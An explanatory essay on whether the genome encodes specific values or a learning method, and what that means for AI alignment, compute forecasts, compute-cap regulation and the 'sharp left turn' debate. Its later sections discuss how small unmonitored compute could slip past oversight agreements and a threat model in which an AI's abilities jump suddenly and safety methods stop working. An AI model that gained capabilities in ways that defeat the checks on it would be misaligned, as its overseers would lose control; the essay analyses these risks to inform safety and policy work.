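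At 400 bits a line, the figure used earlier for reward functions, a million lines would take 400 million bits, or about 6 per cent of the human genome's capacity. A billion lines would take 65 times the whole capacity. Genome size therefore rules out only the longer lists, although Worden's stricter limit of about ten million bits for the design of a brain would rule out a million lines too. Shuvaev and colleagues' results further weaken the argument from size, because their short codes gave large networks working skills before any training. A few compact rules might similarly produce many separate preferences.

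Miller makes a related point about bodies. Thousands of genes and regulatory elements interact to build even a finger, and nobody concludes that genes can't build fingers just because biologists can't fully trace the developmental pathways. In his view, our inability to imagine how genes could code for a fear of death is equally weak evidence that they can't.

This is a good reply to anyone who relies on a failure of imagination, but Turner identifies a specific obstacle. Development controls where the cells that form a finger grow, whereas a learned concept may form in different places in different brains. The compression results don't address this obstacle either, because Shuvaev and colleagues' code generated both the circuits that recognised digits and their connections to the output. It never had to locate something the network had learned on its own. A closer test would fix a short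 code in advance, let several networks learn from different data, and check whether the code could still connect a reward to the same concept in each.

Even if values were heritable, that would not show that genes specify them directly. A gene that made other people's company slightly more rewarding could change someone's friendships, career and politics without specifying a value about any of them.

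### Giving an AI human-like drives

Turner thinks the answer matters for alignment either way. If the genome can point to learned concepts, developers may be able to copy its method and make an AI care about a concept they choose. If it can't, people come to care about their families without such a method, and developers might achieve something similar with simple rewards and suitable experience.

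The second possibility makes the choice of rewards especially important. A snake with human intelligence that grew up in a human family would probably value very different things than the family's children do, because its inborn rewards would be different. Byrnes therefore wants researchers to figure out how human social instincts work, including those behind compassion and the desire for approval.

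The mechanism that lets the word "spider" trigger a flinch might also let abstract thoughts trigger instinctive reactions. If an inborn circuit produces distress at the sound of crying, a letter about a friend's bereavement could eventually trigger the same distress, although the genome contains nothing about letters or bereavement.

Byrnes does not expect developers to copy these circuits by default. In *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI*, he predicts that people will design a learning algorithm somewhat like the cortex's and then add their own reward function, starting with whatever is easy. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is a system as capable as a person across most tasks.) Such a system could learn as well as a person but lack the rewards that lead people to care about one another.

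If the genome instead carries many specific values, a short list of simple rewards would leave out part of what makes people humane. Developers might then try to put the values into a network's initial weights, as the genome-like codes did with skills. But Shuvaev and colleagues first had to train a network in the skill, so developers would first need a network that already had the right values. Later training could also gradually erase the values, just as the network that started with digit weights seemed to have to unlearn them when it was trained on clothing images. A fixed reward circuit, by contrast, would keep influencing the network as it learned.

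Even well-chosen rewards do not determine values exactly. Most people would refuse to press a button that gave them endless pleasure but killed a relative. Reward has shaped what they care about without becoming the main thing they want. An artificial system that has already learned good values may likewise keep them when an easier source of reward appears. But developers can't tell what a system values just by reading its reward function.

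### One graphics card, or at least a thousand times more

The answer also affects forecasts of how much computation an AI with human abilities would need. If evolution mainly supplied knowledge, developers have to supply that knowledge through training data and the computation to process it, or copy it from a model that already has it. If evolution mainly supplied a learning method, someone who found that method could suddenly build capable systems with much less computation.

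Byrnes guesses that an AI that thinks as well and as fast as a person would need only about one consumer graphics card, even to train from scratch. He bases this mostly on estimates of how much computation the brain does, and less on how little data people need. He also thinks people can work out how to build such an AI without rerunning evolution. He argues in *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI* that learning algorithms follow fairly simple principles but take a lot of computation to run, so they suit human design better than an automated search that would have to run each candidate many times.

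The June 2026 LessWrong essay on sample efficiency estimates that training such a system would take at least a thousand times more computation than the best consumer graphics card could supply. It also predicts that most ways of saving data, such as world models, will require more computation. Once trained, the system might still fit on one card.

A rough calculation shows what these estimates mean in practice. Assume that a card performs 10^14 operations a second and that training takes 18 years, like a human childhood. If the work can be divided among many cards, the same training could take a month:

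| | Operations in total | Cards needed to finish in 18 years | Cards needed to finish in a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Byrnes's guess | 5.7 × 10^22 | 1 | 216 |
| The essay's minimum | 5.7 × 10^25 | 1,000 | 216,000 |

A government could probably find a site with 216,000 cards from its purchases and electricity use, but would have little chance of finding every group that owned 216. If Byrnes is right, limits on large computing centres would therefore stop working soon after the method became public, and governments would have to rely on keeping the method secret or on defences against its misuse. If the essay is right, such limits could still slow the training of new systems, but would not stop people from running copies of a trained one.

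### Less computation does not mean less data

Recent progress may seem to support Byrnes. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026), Jared Kaplan, chief science officer of the AI company Anthropic, writes that most of the recent gains in what models can do have come from algorithmic progress. Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, with fewer than 10^26 operations.

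However, algorithmic progress in this sense usually means needing less computation. Epoch AI's *Capabilities Index*, which combines many tests into one scale, describes better software as a way to reach the same capability with less training compute. Software can improve in this way without reducing the amount of data needed. For example, a mixture-of-experts model uses only some of its weights for each token. If it uses an eighth of them, it can process the same text with roughly an eighth of the computation.

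In an outside estimate posted as a reply on *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), Vladimir Nesov guesses that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 models use about 450 billion weights for each token and were trained on about 60 tokens for each of those weights. That would be 27 trillion tokens, 135,000 times as many as Patel thinks a person encounters by adulthood. At the usual six operations per weight and token, training would take about 7.3 × 10^25 operations, below Kaplan's figure. A model can take little compute to train by current standards and still use vastly more text than a person.

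Capabilities can also rise because a model gets more practice. According to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026), Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet were almost equally good at predicting text after pretraining, but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of capabilities. Kaplan uses this comparison to show how much reinforcement learning can add. These gains come from more attempts at tasks, a kind of experience that people seem to need much less of.

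### What compute limits could still do

Savings in computation matter for regulation, though, even if the data requirement stays the same. backslashN, a LessWrong user, worries that Anthropic's figures undermine proposed international agreements that depend on checking who has large amounts of computing power. One such proposal, Plan A, would make algorithmic advances public and monitor every computing centre large enough to exploit them. If capable models need less computation than Plan A assumes, smaller, unmonitored centres could become dangerous sooner.

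Nesov replies that Kaplan's statement covers most of the year's Claude models, so the strongest may have used more compute. If one of those took 3 × 10^26 operations and newer methods are three times as efficient, matching it would still take 10^26 operations. On the assumption used above, that would take 10,000 consumer cards over three years.

Some improvements also help large training runs more than small ones. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives a hypothetical example in which a mixture-of-experts design makes training 1.1 times as efficient at 10^20 operations and four times as efficient at 10^25. Publishing such an improvement would do little for a small secret project, but a learning method that worked on a single graphics card would be much harder to contain.

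Governments could also limit the computation that companies use for research, which might delay the discovery of such a method. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) propose that companies move much of their computing power away from capabilities research and that auditors verify how they use it. They estimate that a 15 per cent cap from January 2027 would delay an "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves AI, by about a year.

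Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a simple model of research:

progress ∝ labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45

With the same amount of labour, cutting research compute to 30 per cent of its former level would slow progress to about 58 per cent of its former rate. This estimate comes from a formula for research that needs large experiments. If Byrnes's method can be tested on a few GPUs, a cap on compute would delay its discovery by less.

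### Why human abilities rose so suddenly

People have much the same brains as their ancestors of 100,000 years ago, but they have gone from stone tools to nuclear weapons. Some alignment researchers take this as a warning that AI could undergo a "sharp left turn", in which its abilities suddenly improve across many fields and the methods that kept it safe stop working. Pope (2023) argues in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* that the human rise had a cause that AI training lacks.

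Pope writes that in most species, each generation learns a great deal, but that learning is lost when the generation dies, so only genetic changes accumulate. Human culture changed this by letting people pass on some of what they had learned. Pope assumes that a brain makes two updates a second, or about 1.2 billion in a 20-year generation. If culture keeps only one ten-thousandth of what those updates produce, it still advances about 100,000 times faster than genetic evolution, which gets one update per generation.

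Gradient descent, by contrast, keeps improving the same weights throughout a training run, so an AI has no similar store of discarded learning to start using. Developers usually train each new model from scratch, but Pope argues that reusing earlier runs would help little because each new model takes much more computation than the last. If computation grew tenfold each time, all the earlier runs together would have used only about 11 per cent as much as the newest. Kaplan's figures weaken this assumption, since some new models advanced the frontier with fairly modest amounts of computation. But even ten earlier runs as large as the newest would add only ten times its computation, far less than the 100,000-fold gain Pope attributes to culture.

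Pope thinks people became so versatile because culture kept widening what each generation could learn from, rather than because evolution made a small change to the brain. On this view, an AI should become more general as its training data broaden, and the human example gives no reason to expect a sudden jump in generality without new data.

The main reply disputes Pope's account of evolution. Many animals already pass on information outside their genes, as when the young imitate their parents. If they could do this long before human culture took off, the loss of each lifetime's learning can't be the whole reason the rise came so late. Culture may instead have started a second search, which found fire, symbolic language and trade. Nobody knows exactly what set off that search, so the history does not rule out a similar discovery in AI. A reader defended Pope, arguing that imitation conveys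 how to do something but not why it works, and that other animals rarely build on what earlier generations learned. That defence still explains the rise mainly by culture's ability to accumulate knowledge, but it doesn't show why that ability appeared when it did.

Another reply, which does not depend on what evolution wasted, comes from a comment on the forum version of Pope's post. The commenter imagines mathematicians who spend a month in a locked building with pens and paper and come out knowing more mathematics, despite having no new data. The commenter says that the language models of the time had no comparable way to keep improving their own weights. In *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse* (2025), Byrnes uses "sharp left turn" to mean the point at which AI systems gain this kind of open-ended learning. In that sense of the term, the human example matters because it shows how far such learning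 can go without a new brain.

Pope concedes that AI could improve very quickly if AI systems did AI research or gathered their own training data. He expects either process to be less abrupt than the rise of human culture, and thinks researchers can study both in existing systems. AI systems now contribute to AI research. Tadepalli reports an estimate by the evaluation organisation METR that AI caused 80 per cent of the past year's acceleration in Anthropic's research, but puts the share below half after accounting for extra research compute.

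How suddenly AI improves next may depend on what current systems lack. If the missing piece is a single learning method, as Byrnes believes, abilities could jump soon after someone finds it. The LessWrong essay suggests that several familiar pieces are missing instead, such as better world models and continual learning, which developers could add one at a time.
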